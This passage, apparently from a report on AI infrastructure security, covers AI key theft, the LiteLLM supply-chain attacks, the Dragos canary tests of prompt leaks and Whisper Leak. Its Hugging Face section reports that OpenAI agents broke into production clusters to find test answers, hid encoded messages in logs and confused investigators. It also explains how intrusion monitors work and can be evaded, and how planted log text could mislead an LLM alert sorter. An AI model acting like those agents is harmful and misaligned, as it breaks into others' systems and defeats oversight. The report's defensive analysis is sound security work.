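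Some buyers may want the models' answers as training data. OpenCode, which lost customers' keys on 16 October, called the attack a distillation attempt, and Railway suspects the same purpose. Neither company identifies the final buyer, and Wiz does not attribute the thefts to any AI laboratory.

Criminals have long resold stolen card numbers and streaming accounts. A stolen AI key is unusual in how much it can cost its owner, because model providers charge for every token, whereas a streaming account has a fixed fee however many people use it.

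### The poisoned LiteLLM releases

Thieves can also collect keys by tampering with software that their victims install, which is called a supply-chain attack. Attackers compromised the AI gateway LiteLLM this way twice in 2026. In March, attackers published malicious versions on PyPI, the public index programmers use to install Python packages. TechRadar's *Massive supply-chain attack sees terabytes of data* links the theft to a compromised security scanner. Investigators later connected the campaign to the group TeamPCP, and Australian police have charged two alleged members.

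In August, the security company Hudson Rock analysed a 153-gigabyte archive of stolen material and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains. Ofonagoro (2026), in *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations*, adds that the releases may have exposed hundreds of thousands of the automated systems that companies use to build and release software. A company's presence in the archive means its credentials may have leaked, but not that anyone used them.

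The second attack, in October, had a different cause. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) gives the company's own account. On 27 May someone at LiteLLM put a configuration file in a public repository by mistake. It contained the master key to an internal tool for running AI agents. Staff soon noticed, removed the file and identified the keys to revoke, but never revoked the master key.

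On 10 October an attacker used it to enter the tool and found a GitHub token there. The agents needed this token only to propose changes to code, but it belonged to an owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation and gave the attacker control of every repository. The attacker used the token to extract more secrets, including two engineers' tokens, and searched other internal systems, mainly for keys to AI models.

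LiteLLM had strengthened its release process after March. The changes included signed software images and a publishing account tied to one office laptop, according to the German magazine IT-Administrator. But in the week of the attack the company had relaxed the approval rule to ship bug fixes faster, so any two engineers could start and approve a release. The attacker used the owner's token to make the process fetch its code from "Berri-AI/litellm" instead of "BerriAI/litellm", then started and approved a release with the stolen tokens. Wang concedes that the attacker could have removed the approval rule anyway with the owner's token alone.

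The malicious version of LiteLLM, 1.107.0, was on PyPI for an hour and 44 minutes on 21 October. Its code ran every time Python started, even in programs that never used LiteLLM, and collected cloud logins and AI keys. Martin (2026) reports in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* that Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads. Automated systems often download the same package many times, so the number of victims is probably smaller. About four and a half hours after the upload, the attacker was already testing stolen Amazon credentials to see which AI models they could reach.

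Checking the signature could not have stopped this release, because LiteLLM's own process built and signed it. A signature proves only where a package came from and that nobody has altered it since. However, Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that the build record for the container image contained the misspelt repository name. A customer whose software compared that name with the correct one could have rejected the image automatically.

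Pinning would have worked better. A programmer who pins a package specifies the exact version to install, preferably with its hash, so a new release has no effect until someone changes the number. But pinning also blocks automatic security fixes, and LiteLLM has needed several. A compromise is to wait a day or so before installing routine releases and to install urgent fixes by hand. A one-day wait would have avoided version 1.107.0.

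### Protecting keys

Limiting each credential to the permissions it needs, known as least privilege, would probably have made the most difference at LiteLLM. With a token that could only propose changes in one repository, the attacker could not have taken over the release process. At Railway, the same principle would have denied the build credential access to the workflow system, where the attacker found the source code.

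Short-lived keys expire after minutes or hours, and programs fetch new ones automatically. Nobody remembered to revoke LiteLLM's master key, which still worked 136 days after its exposure. A key that lasted a day would have expired long before October. Expiry would also have prevented the heavy use of Wiz's two keys, which began after several days, but not the tests in the first half hour. It gives less protection while an intruder is still inside and can request new credentials, and Railway's attacker got in partly with temporary credentials.

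Environment variables are a convenient place for keys because every programming language can read them. But any code running in the same process can usually read them too, and programs sometimes print them in logs or error reports. A secret store is a separate service that releases a key only to a program that proves its identity, and it records each request. A secret store might have stopped the first Fireworks intruder if the stolen internal credentials had no permission to use it. Encryption alone is not enough, because an attacker may also reach the means of decryption, as happened at Railway.

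Key binding makes a copied key useless elsewhere. In the simplest form, the provider accepts the key only from a list of network addresses. Such a list would have blocked the first test of both keys that Wiz traced, because that test came from a home connection. A stronger form requires the program using the key to prove with each request that it also holds a second secret, which never leaves its machine. Neither form would stop an intruder who can run programs on the authorised machine, as the attackers did on Fireworks' development machines. Address lists are also awkward on hosting platforms, where many customers may share an address.

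A spending cap limits the bill from a stolen key, though it doesn't prevent the theft. In Global Security Mag's *OpenCode breach exposes AI credentials, triggers unauthorized charges* (2026), Seemant Sehgal, head of the security company BreachLock, recommends a separate key for each project and a cap set at the provider. The cap should be set in money rather than in number of calls, because the cost of a call varies widely. A low cap may cut off honest users on a busy day.

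Caps on individual keys fail if the thief can create more keys. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* describes an attacker who continually created and deleted accounts inside a victim's cloud to get round its rate limits, and watched the billing page to see how much the victim owed. The cap therefore has to cover the whole organisation, and the credentials that programs use must not have permission to raise it.

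None of these measures would have protected the Notion chats or the Uber drivers' records once attackers could read the files at Fireworks. Customers can best protect that kind of data by sending the supplier less of it and having old copies deleted.

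## Detecting an intrusion: Hugging Face, July 2026

In July 2026 an intruder got into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets, and spent about two and a half days there. Hugging Face's monitoring tools raised alerts about parts of the intrusion as it happened, but the company did not connect them in time to keep the intruder out of several internal clusters. It published a short disclosure on 16 July and a detailed timeline on 27 July. Together they show which signs of the break-in the tools recorded and why those records were not enough to stop the intruder in time.

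### From one dataset to several clusters

Hugging Face processes uploaded datasets so that visitors can view and search them. A dataset can include a configuration file that specifies where the data is and how the processing software should read it. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that a malicious dataset exploited this software to run code on a processing worker, one of the programs that prepare datasets.

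Hugging Face's later timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), describes two separate ways in, which the Italian IT company noze summarises in *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. First, the software checked the web addresses from which a dataset loaded data against an approved list, but it had no such check for files on the worker itself. The intruder could therefore read the worker's source code and its environment variables, which contained keys. The second weakness was a template that could run code, the same class of flaw as the one in SGLang's chat templates.

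The worker ran in a container on a node, which is one machine in a cluster. From there the intruder started another container with access to the node's whole disk, took control of the node, and spread to ten more. It also collected credentials, including one for a service that several clusters shared. Someone had given that service full administrator rights by mistake, so this one credential gave the intruder control of several clusters late on Saturday 11 July. With a stolen key to the company's private network, the intruder could reach another 181 devices.

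The intruders were the OpenAI agents mentioned earlier, which were looking for the answers to the test they were taking (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*).

Hugging Face found that the agents had opened five datasets containing solutions to security exercises, and no other customer content. Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* (2026) instead reports three partial datasets, citing a review by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit. The agents also read records of searches on the dataset server. Hugging Face found no tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces, which are small applications that users host on the platform. The agents gained permission to change the company's internal code, but noze reports that a review found no unauthorised changes and that published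 packages still matched their hashes.

Some of the preventive measures worked. According to Intelliway's *An AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026), the credential store refused 84 operations, a list of permitted addresses blocked a database connection, and another rule stopped a malicious build script. Intelliway also credits the defences for the failure of every command to change cloud resources. This claim is less convincing, because Forlini quotes a Hugging Face employee who found that the agents had sent every destructive cloud command in a mode that only simulates the result.

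### How detectors recognise an intruder

The simplest way to detect an intruder is to compare logs, network traffic and machine behaviour with signatures, or descriptions of known attacks. A signature might be the hash of a malicious program, a network address that criminals have used, or a typical piece of attack code. Signatures are quick to check, and an analyst can easily see why one matched. At Hugging Face, a signature could have caught the malicious template, which noze describes as having a classic form.

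Signatures would have been less useful against the agents' communications. The agents sent commands and stolen data through ordinary public websites and Hugging Face datasets, so a list of suspicious addresses would probably have missed this traffic. The agents also compressed and scrambled the data. When investigators searched the logs for stolen secrets in plain form, they found only a quarter as many as they did after reproducing the scrambling key.

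Anomaly detection starts from normal activity instead. The software learns, for example, that dataset workers fetch files and write results to a database, and it reports a worker that does something else. It can therefore catch an attack nobody has seen before. At Hugging Face it could have reported a worker requesting cloud credentials, or an administrator's credential suddenly appearing on several clusters on a Saturday night. But normal activity changes all the time, so a new product or an engineer working late can look just as unusual as an intruder.

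Host monitoring records what happens on each machine, such as which programs start, which files they open and which permissions they request. Its rules usually describe suspicious behaviour rather than a particular piece of malware, so they can work even if the intruder used an unknown flaw to get in. For example, one rule might raise an alert when a program that reads datasets starts a command line, and another when a container requests access to the node's disk. The records should go to another machine immediately, because an intruder who controls the node may be able to delete them.

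After Hugging Face published its timeline of the attack, Elastic, which sells monitoring software, matched the stages to rules it already offered. This is useful to its customers, but testing how well the rules work would also require running them on a cluster doing ordinary work and counting the false alarms.

Network monitoring records which machines communicate, when, and how much data they exchange, even when the traffic is encrypted. It could have detected the machine that the agents added to Hugging Face's private network using the stolen key. OpenNMS (2026), another monitoring company, recommends raising an alert for any unexpected machine. After the attack, Hugging Face used network monitoring records to rule out bulk copying of its dataset server's database.

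Correlation combines weak signals from all these sources. Suppose a worker reads an unusual file, its account requests new credentials three minutes later, and a container with access to the whole disk then starts on the same node. Each event could be innocent on its own, but the sequence is hard to explain that way. To detect the sequence, the software needs accurate timestamps and a way to link events to the same account or machine. Companies usually collect the records for this in a security information and event management (SIEM) system.

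According to Hugging Face's disclosure, correlation exposed the compromise. But according to noze's summary of the timeline, the SIEM and the host monitoring both produced signals, yet the system did not raise their severity as it should have, and the signals did not form a single picture while the attack was running. Both accounts can be right if correlation worked but came late. Rob T. Lee, who helped write the Cloud Security Alliance's review, explains in an article for the training organisation SANS that the agents' early probes were individually too weak to trigger an escalation.

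Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach someone within minutes on any day of the week. This suggests the weekend delayed its response, although the disclosure does not give the length of any delay.

Failed requests might have been a good early warning. Most of the agents' actions failed, and a legitimate program has little reason to keep requesting credentials it isn't allowed to have. Counting refused requests for each account takes little effort and doesn't require knowing which flaw let the intruder in. Decoy secrets can also provide reliable alerts, since no legitimate program should use them.

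### Why most alerts are false

Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose a company records 10 million events a day, of which 100 are malicious. Its detector catches 99% of the malicious events and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of the harmless ones. Each day it will produce 99 true alerts and about 10,000 false ones, so only about 1% of its alerts will be true.

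The general formula comes from Bayes' theorem:

Share of alerts that are real = (p × d) / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the share of events that are malicious (0.00001 in this example), d is the detection rate (0.99) and f is the false-alarm rate (0.001). The table shows what happens if the company lowers only f.

| False-alarm rate | True alerts a day | False alerts a day | Share of alerts that are real |
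|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99 | About 10,000 | About 1% |
| 0.01% | 99 | About 1,000 | About 9% |
| 0.001% | 99 | About 100 | About 50% |

Raising the detection rate to 100% would add only one true alert a day. Reducing false alarms would help far more, because harmless events outnumber malicious ones by 100,000 to one.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Stefan Axelsson, 2000) argues that the false-alarm rate, rather than the ability to recognise attacks, limits how useful a detector can be. Axelsson imagined a small computer installation that produced a million records a day, about 20 of them from attacks. If a detector caught every attack and raised a false alarm on only one harmless record in 100,000, only about two-thirds of its alerts would be real.

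The main burden is the time people spend checking alerts. If an analyst needs five minutes for each alert, the 10,000 that arrive every day take more than 800 hours, or about 100 working days. People who see too many false alarms reasonably stop believing them, which OpenNMS calls alert fatigue.

Correlation can greatly improve these figures. Suppose the company has two detectors with the rates in the first row of the table and raises an alert only when both flag the same event. If their errors are independent, both will flag about 98 malicious events and 10 harmless ones, so about 91% of the alerts will be real. In practice the errors are rarely independent. For example, a software update can make a machine start new programs and contact new addresses at the same time, which would set off both detectors.

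An intrusion also consists of many events, and a defender does not have to catch all of them. Hugging Face recovered 7,677 of the agents' actions from Saturday 11 July alone. Suppose, for illustration, that each had left one event in a log of 10 million, and that a poor detector caught only 1% of them. It would still have produced about 77 true alerts, but with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, it would also have produced about 10,000 false ones. Hugging Face seems to have had a similar problem, with several real signals that did not stand out.

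### Sorting alerts with a language model

Hugging Face uses a language model to sort its alerts. Other software collects signals from across the company's systems, and the model then separates those that look serious from the routine ones. A model can consider context that is hard to put into a fixed rule. For example, it could read a job's description and judge whether the job had a reason to open a particular file.

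A sorter like this is a second detector, so the same arithmetic applies. If it receives the 99 true alerts and 10,000 false ones from the example above, and passes on 95% of the true ones and 2% of the false ones, the analysts receive about 94 true alerts and 200 false ones. Nearly a third of the alerts they see are then real, but the sorter has discarded five true ones. In its disclosure, Hugging Face credits its sorter with helping to find the intrusion but gives no error rates, so it is hard to judge how much the sorter contributed.

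An intruder may also be able to mislead the model. A language model receives its instructions and the log as one stream of text, and it can treat part of the log as an instruction. Intruders can write some of what goes into a log, because logs contain file names, dataset titles and error messages. An intruder could use one of these to claim that the activity is an authorised test and that the alert should have low priority. This is a form of prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in the material a model processes.

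The agents at Hugging Face sometimes hid encoded messages in error text, according to noze. They also confused the investigators, apparently unintentionally, by leaving a lot of misleading material. Red Sky Alliance's *Rebuilding Hugging Face*, a repost of an article from The Register, describes thousands of lines of incoherent text in the logs. The agents had also scattered code from security exercises across the machines, and it closely resembled rootkits, which are programs that hide an intruder's presence.

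The company can limit the damage from planted text in several ways. It can give the model mainly facts that the intruder cannot easily write, such as the time, account and type of action. It can send the most serious kinds of alert straight to a person, regardless of how the model classifies them. Analysts can also check a random sample of the alerts the model discarded. The model should not have permission to delete records or change the detectors, so that a successful deception affects one alert rather than the whole system.

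### Reconstructing the attack

After containing an attack, a company has to find out what the intruder read, which keys they took and whether they left a way back in. Much of Hugging Face's evidence came from the agents' own logs. While stopping the attack, its staff retrieved these logs from a machine outside the company that the agents had used as their base. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's explanation of how it matched the logs with records from its own systems.

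The investigators had 17,613 actions to examine, which they sorted into about 6,280 groups, according to the interactive replay in Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*. Reading them all by hand was impractical, so Hugging Face used AI agents to reconstruct the order of events, list the credentials involved, and separate real damage from decoy activity. The agents also extracted indicators of compromise, traces such as addresses and file names that help to find the same intruder elsewhere. The company estimates that this took hours instead of days.

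Hugging Face first tried commercial models, which Forlini identifies as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, but they refused much of the work. Investigating the attack meant sending the models large numbers of real attack commands and pieces of exploit code. The providers' safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so they blocked these requests. noze adds that the safeguards treated taking an exploit apart the same way as using one.

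These safeguards are also detectors, and they have a harder version of the problem security teams have with alerts. Attackers and investigators may send exactly the same code, so better analysis of the code cannot always separate them, and the provider needs to know who sent it. SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack* mentions programmes at OpenAI and Anthropic that restrict access to their most capable security models. Such a programme might help a company that has joined in advance, but it is less useful to one that has to apply during a break-in.

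Hugging Face turned to GLM 5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai whose weights anyone can download. It ran a compressed version on its own machines, where no outside provider could block the requests. This also kept the attack data, including stolen credentials, inside the company. The model helped decode the agents' scrambled messages, which was easier because the agents had left some of their encryption keys behind.

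Hugging Face advises other companies to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it, but says this is not an argument against safeguards on commercial models. Nvidia used the incident to argue more broadly that defenders need open models they can inspect and adapt. In response, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he supports open models without dangerous capabilities but rejects the claim that open access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, Help Net Security reports. The incident supports Nvidia's narrower point that a defender benefited from having an open model, but it does not show whether defenders or attackers would benefit more overall.

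Even with this help, the investigators could not always tell whether a suspicious file was dangerous. When in doubt, they rebuilt the machine from a clean copy, and they eventually replaced about a third of the company's infrastructure. Lee argues that rebuilding is better than relying on a reconstruction of events that may include false evidence. It is expensive, but nobody has to decide whether each suspicious file is a rootkit or a leftover from an exercise.

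### What is different in an AI cluster

Alarms for unusually large transfers work less well in an AI cluster than in an office, where people mostly send documents. A training job may write a checkpoint of several terabytes, then transfer almost nothing for hours. An alarm with a low threshold will go off whenever someone saves a model, but a threshold high enough to allow this may also allow someone to steal one. Comparing each transfer with the list of scheduled jobs should work better, because a large copy that belongs to no job or goes to an unfamiliar destination is suspicious. This comparison would not have helped much at Hugging Face, where the agents targeted a few small datasets.

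AI clusters also routinely run unfamiliar code. Researchers submit new programs to training clusters all day, and hosting platforms run their customers' code. A new program is therefore a weaker reason for an alert than it would be on a server that only runs a company's website, so detection has to concentrate on what the code tries to access. A job that reads its training data is normal, while one that tries to read another job's credentials or the node's whole disk probably isn't.

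Good isolation makes detection easier. If dataset workers never need the cloud service that issues credentials to machines, the company can block their access to it and treat every attempt to reach it as a serious alert. Hugging Face blocked this access across the cluster after the attack, according to noze. It also tightened the rules on which containers its clusters may start. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told SC Media that teams give the systems that process datasets almost no security scrutiny because they regard them as plumbing.

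The intruder's speed also matters, though not only for AI clusters. The 7,677 actions on Saturday averaged about one every 11 seconds. Willison (2026) quotes Hugging Face's conclusion that "machine-speed offense makes ordinary weaknesses more expensive for defenders". A human could have found the same flaws, but the agents could try many more routes and quickly replace those that failed. They also received data through more than a hundred single-use web addresses, so blocking them one at a time would have achieved little.

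The agents' behaviour may also reveal them. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) lists repeated actions, many tasks running in parallel and invented material in the logs as signs of an AI intruder. At Hugging Face, the agents sometimes repeated a step that had already succeeded, or followed a sophisticated attack with a pointless command. A detector could look for these patterns, but they come from one incident, and better agents may not show them.

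A company can respond faster by letting software act on alerts without waiting for a person. This is risky when 99% of alerts are false, because the software would mostly interrupt legitimate work. A sensible compromise is to automate only steps that are easy to reverse, such as suspending a credential for a few minutes, and only for the most reliable alerts. Shutting down a cluster can destroy days of training, so a person should usually make that decision.

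## Testing where prompts go: the Dragos canary experiment

Hugging Face could search its own logs after its break-in, but a customer who sends a prompt to another company's inference server can't search that server's logs. The customer has to trust the provider about who reads the prompt and how long anyone keeps it. From July to November 2026, a team led by HD Moore, chief research officer at the industrial cybersecurity firm Dragos, tested what happens to prompts from the outside, using the baited prompts mentioned earlier, about two million in all. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reports break-ins at three providers, theft of prompts, and Zero Data Retention settings that had no effect.

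### How a planted secret locates a leak

A canary token is a planted fake secret that nobody has a legitimate reason to use, so any use of it reveals a leak. Security teams used canaries before they started putting them in prompts. In 2024, researchers at the security firm Permiso deliberately leaked an Amazon Web Services (AWS) key on GitHub, and within minutes someone was using it to run a sex-chat service, according to Krebs on Security's *A Single Cloud Compromise Can Feed an Army of AI Sex Bots* (2024). Permiso knew where its key had leaked and wanted to see what the thief would do, whereas Moore had to find out where the leaks were.

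According to Under30CEO's *AI Data Privacy Gap*, each of his prompts carried a one-time web link, a fake login and a real AWS key to an empty account. The team also planted links to private code repositories. Dragos controlled the servers and accounts behind these secrets, so it could record every attempt to use them.

Moore put each secret in only one request to one provider, according to UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains*. If a stranger tried a key, Moore could look it up in his records and find the provider, model, time and privacy setting for that request. If he had sent the same key to ten providers, he couldn't have told from the key which one had leaked it.

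That identifies the company that received the request, but that company may have passed it on. To locate a leak along the route, Moore sent identical requests for the same model through different resellers and compared the results. If secrets leak whenever requests end up at one company, regardless of the reseller, that company is the likely source. The team also mapped about 2,000 routes using error messages and the machines that fetched images mentioned in prompts. Hundreds of the routes included a system Dragos could not identify.

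The method misses any copied prompt whose secret nobody tries. A provider could train a model on the prompt, or an employee could read it, without setting off an alarm. If a thief has ten stolen secrets and a 1% chance of trying each one, the chance that at least one reveals the theft is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%. With 200 secrets, it is about 87%. Using many canaries therefore makes detection much more likely, but the leaks that Moore found are still a minimum.

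Some alarms are also stronger evidence than others. A malware scanner may open a link automatically, but it is hard to think of an innocent reason to log in with a password from someone else's prompt.

### Break-ins at three providers

According to The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026), intruders had access to data at three inference providers, and none of the providers knew until Dragos told them. The earliest access dates from mid-July. Dragos has not named the providers. One attacker seems to have broken into two of them, because a single rented server used secrets from both.

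In the largest case, the attacker stole every request Dragos sent during a few short periods in late October, which together contained a couple of hundred AWS keys. The attacker began testing some of the keys within hours, making tens of thousands of calls to list stored files, search two AWS services where customers keep passwords, and try to create new users. Creating a user would have kept the attacker's access to the account after its owner cancelled the key. Dragos concludes that the attacker almost certainly copied real customers' prompts too, since the provider was processing them alongside the bait. This inference is reasonable, but canaries cannot confirm it.

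Some of the stolen keys came from requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran. A request normally arrives at an entry server, which checks the customer's account and the form of the request before passing it to the inference server. A rejected request never reaches the inference server, so the attacker cannot have copied it from that server's memory or from a store of finished conversations. Moore infers that the attacker was copying traffic where it first arrived. A log of incoming requests could have held the same material, although it would probably have covered more than a few short periods.

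In the other two break-ins, some of the stolen requests carried the Zero Data Retention flag, according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026). The providers may not have stored these requests, since an intruder can copy prompts as they arrive, before the provider deletes them.

### Resellers with logging turned on

Dragos also found people reading prompts without breaking into anything. On an inference marketplace, sellers offer access to models, and each request goes to the cheapest seller. A seller can keep everything customers send by switching on ordinary request logging. Cybernews reports that several resellers could do this without exploiting a flaw or bypassing the platform's controls.

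The sellers that Dragos traced looked like individuals on home internet connections. One seller, who used a Mac in France, took passwords from two prompts and tried to log in with them by hand, then tried several AWS keys from the same computer. Dragos had sent one of those keys through a different router, or AI gateway, which was passing some of its traffic to the marketplace without telling customers. The router's operator has since told Dragos that it has stopped doing this.

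Other evidence supports the finding that routers are a weak point. *Исследователь купил 6 ТБ данных Anthropic Claude с китайского LLM-маршрутизатора* (2026) reports that the security researcher Chaofan Shou found working credentials in about 6 terabytes of session data from a Chinese router, including some that could open systems at Xiaomi and Huawei. Coinlive summarises a study of 28 paid and 400 free routers in which 17 (about 4%) accessed the researchers' canary AWS credentials. Most of the free services came from public communities, so the figure is weak evidence about established companies.

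### Prompts marked for Zero Data Retention

Zero Data Retention is a provider's promise not to store a prompt or its answer after serving the request. Between July and October, one Chinese AI laboratory's systems opened the secret links in more than half of the prompts that Dragos sent to the laboratory's models. They opened links in about two-thirds of the prompts marked for Zero Data Retention or "no data collection", so there is no sign that the marking made a difference.

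Moore later told Reuters that the laboratory was MiniMax, according to The Standard's *Data from Chinese AI firm MiniMax accessed by unidentified parties, researcher says*. The links were usually opened two to three days after the request, from a connection in Singapore. They were opened only when a request reached MiniMax's own cloud, never when another company ran MiniMax's models independently. This suggests that the cause is in MiniMax's service rather than in its models' weights.

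MiniMax disputes that this amounted to a leak of conversations. It says a security system extracted links from some forwarded requests, stored them in security logs, and opened some of them to check for threats. It has turned the system off on the routes it has confirmed and deleted the stored links. In the requests it examined, it found no sign that prompts or answers had reached third parties. Atlas Cloud, an American company that resells MiniMax's models, considers this explanation consistent with its own findings but still advises customers to treat any secret they sent to the affected models as exposed.

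The explanation covers the automatic visits reasonably well, but MiniMax's notice does not address two other incidents. In the first, someone posted one secret link in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app, 24 days after Dragos sent the prompt. Six devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes. Dragos had disclosed only the first eight characters of the link, so whoever posted it must have had another source. The Hacker News concludes that this person was reading a stored copy of the whole prompt, but a log of links would have been enough, and MiniMax admits to keeping one. The second incident is harder to explain as a security check. After the automatic visits seemed to stop on 22 October, someone tried to download private code repositories mentioned in prompts to MiniMax. Reuters could not establish who it was or whether they obtained any code.

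American companies also returned to planted links. One large provider was still visiting a link more than two months after Dragos sent it in a single request to the provider's search service.

### Which providers OpenRouter removed

OpenRouter, the model reseller, announced its response on 22 November in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026). It removed three providers and withdrew Zero Data Retention status from 125 endpoints, the entry points that providers offer for particular models. Some belonged to providers that Dragos had flagged, and others lost the status as a precaution. OpenRouter also notified customers who might be affected, and emphasised that the findings showed no breach of its own systems. It is adapting Dragos's method for continuous use and checking network routes for undisclosed forwarding.

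Reports conflict on who the three providers were. ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts y claves* and IT之家's *因提示词和密钥外泄，全球最大 AI API 聚合平台 OpenRouter 清退 3 家服务商* both name Together AI, Phala and Novita, relying on the news site BleepingComputer. But Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* points out that neither OpenRouter nor Dragos has named the removed companies. In its announcement, OpenRouter links to notices from Together AI, Phala and Novita under a heading for providers' security announcements, and says that not every affected provider has published one. That list may well be the origin of the claim, but it does not establish that OpenRouter removed those three.

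The companies reported different failures. At Together AI, an AI coding agent exposed a credential for a GitHub repository, and an outsider used it to download stored samples of prompts sent to MiniMax M3, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K2.6 in June and July. Phala reported a compromised server. Novita described a configuration mistake that sent some requests for MiniMax models to MiniMax's own service between 28 May and 11 November.

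Novita's account involves no intruder, so it does not match any of Dragos's three break-ins. If OpenRouter did remove Novita, the three providers it removed cannot be the three that Dragos found breached, unless Novita also had an undisclosed break-in. If OpenRouter did not remove Novita, the two groups could still be the same. OpenRouter based the removals on its own investigations, so there is no particular reason to expect the groups to match.

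### A promise, a setting and a verified property

For more than five months, Novita's mistake meant that a customer could choose Novita and have a prompt arrive at MiniMax. A Zero Data Retention setting could not prevent this, because it only selects providers by their stated policies. OpenRouter customers, for example, can set `provider.zdr` to true in a request, which restricts it to endpoints with a zero-retention policy. The setting doesn't change what happens on the provider's machines, and Moore notes that it doesn't apply to any company to which the provider forwards the prompt.

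The promise behind the setting can also be narrower than it sounds. OpenRouter's *Zero Data Retention* defines zero data retention as not storing data "for any period of time", but elsewhere OpenRouter defines it as "no routine storage" after processing, with an exception for suspected child sexual abuse material. It is arguable whether a security log like MiniMax's counts as "routine" storage. OpenAI's *Our commitment to zero data retention* makes a similar exception for flagged images, because American law requires the company to report them.

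Large developers also want to keep prompts so they can check them for misuse. Anthropic introduced a 30-day retention period for business customers who use its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). In August, OpenAI was testing a system that would look for misuse across related requests and send the company only a narrow safety signal. Anthropic's policy gives customers less privacy than Zero Data Retention would, but they know their prompts are being kept.

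A property is verified only when somebody has tested it, and the test result can differ greatly from what a setting suggests. A researcher who publishes as cereblab planted a uniquely marked file in a code repository and told the coding tool Grok Build not to open the file. The researcher then intercepted the tool's traffic and found the file and the rest of the repository in an upload to xAI's storage. Turning off "Improve the model" did not stop the upload, because that setting controlled training, not whether the code left the machine (The Hacker News, *Grok Build Uploaded Entire Git Repositories to xAI Storage*, 2026). On 13 July xAI stopped the uploads by changing a setting on its servers. It could presumably reverse the change the same way, so a test result applies only to the time of the test.

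Tangle, a small gateway, explains in *Zero Data Retention (ZDR)* that it excludes independent operators from zero-data-retention requests because it cannot verify where they send them. For the remaining providers, it has verified only that they have agreed to delete data.

### Repeating the test

A customer can run a small version of Moore's experiment with free tokens from Thinkst Canarytokens. The customer creates a new token for every request, records the time, model, provider and privacy setting, and names the provider so the router cannot send the request to another. An AWS token should belong to an account with nothing in it. Sending half the prompts with Zero Data Retention and half without would show whether the setting makes a visible difference.

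The timing of canaries matters as much as their number. The largest theft Dragos found affected only a few short periods, so someone who sends one canary a week could easily miss a similar theft. The customer also has to keep watching after the test, since one planted link resurfaced after 24 days. Moore recommends leaving canaries in ordinary traffic permanently and treating any use of one as an incident.

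Canaries are best at catching thieves who look for credentials, because someone who wants contracts or source code may never touch a key. Raz, Putrevu and colleagues (2026) propose hiding identifying marks in realistic documents, so that software can check for the marks before an AI service takes a document in. This covers material without passwords, but the check has to run somewhere along the document's route, whereas a stolen canary key raises the alarm wherever the thief tries it.

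Dragos's results are strong evidence that prompts leak from some hosts and resellers, especially since MiniMax and Novita have confirmed parts of the forwarding and link collection. They don't show how common leaks are across the industry. The three break-ins are a minimum, but Moore's prompts were also more attractive to thieves than most because each contained a key. The risk also depends on how a team gets access to a model. Buying directly from a large provider removes the resellers, but the provider can still be breached. Running a model on one's own machine keeps prompts away from other companies. The cheapest complete machine that Dragos lists for this costs $6,950, and Dragos considers the approach worthwhile for most teams only when the work is their most sensitive.

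## What encrypted traffic reveals: Whisper Leak

Even a customer who buys directly from a large provider sends prompts over networks owned by others, such as a café or an internet company. TLS encryption stops these network owners from reading the text, but they can still see the size and timing of each packet, the unit in which networks carry data. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) used this information to recognise the topic of conversations with 28 language models. Both researchers work at Microsoft, which has since changed its own service to make this harder.

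### What TLS leaves visible

At the start of a TLS connection, the user's computer checks the server's certificate and agrees on a secret key with the server. Both sides then use that key to encrypt everything they send. They can also tell if anyone has changed a message on the way. But the usual ciphers do not hide a message's length, because they turn each byte into one encrypted byte and add a fixed overhead:

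Encrypted size = original size + overhead

Researchers have long used the sizes and timing of packets to work out which web pages people visit over encrypted connections. Traffic from language models gives an eavesdropper more information, because the models produce an answer one token at a time and most services stream it, sending each token as soon as it is ready. An eavesdropper may therefore learn the length of every token, whereas they would learn only the answer's total length if the service sent it all at once.

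Suppose each packet has 30 bytes of overhead, and an eavesdropper sees packets of 33, 34 and 36 bytes. Subtracting 30 gives token lengths of 3, 4 and 6 bytes, and an English letter takes up one byte. If each token is a word without its space, the text could be "You have cancer" or "The test failed". A longer sequence rules out more sentences but rarely leaves just one. Anyone can work out the overhead by using the service and comparing the packets with the text they receive. Zhang, Wu and colleagues found that it was 102 bytes in DeepSeek's chatbot (*NetEcho*, 2025).

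In *What Was Your Prompt?*, Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024) used a language model to turn token lengths back into sentences. They gave it the surrounding sentences as context and trained it on the assistant's typical style. It accurately reconstructed 29% of the answers and revealed the topic of 55%. Cloudflare, which runs models for other companies, responded by adding text of random length to each token.

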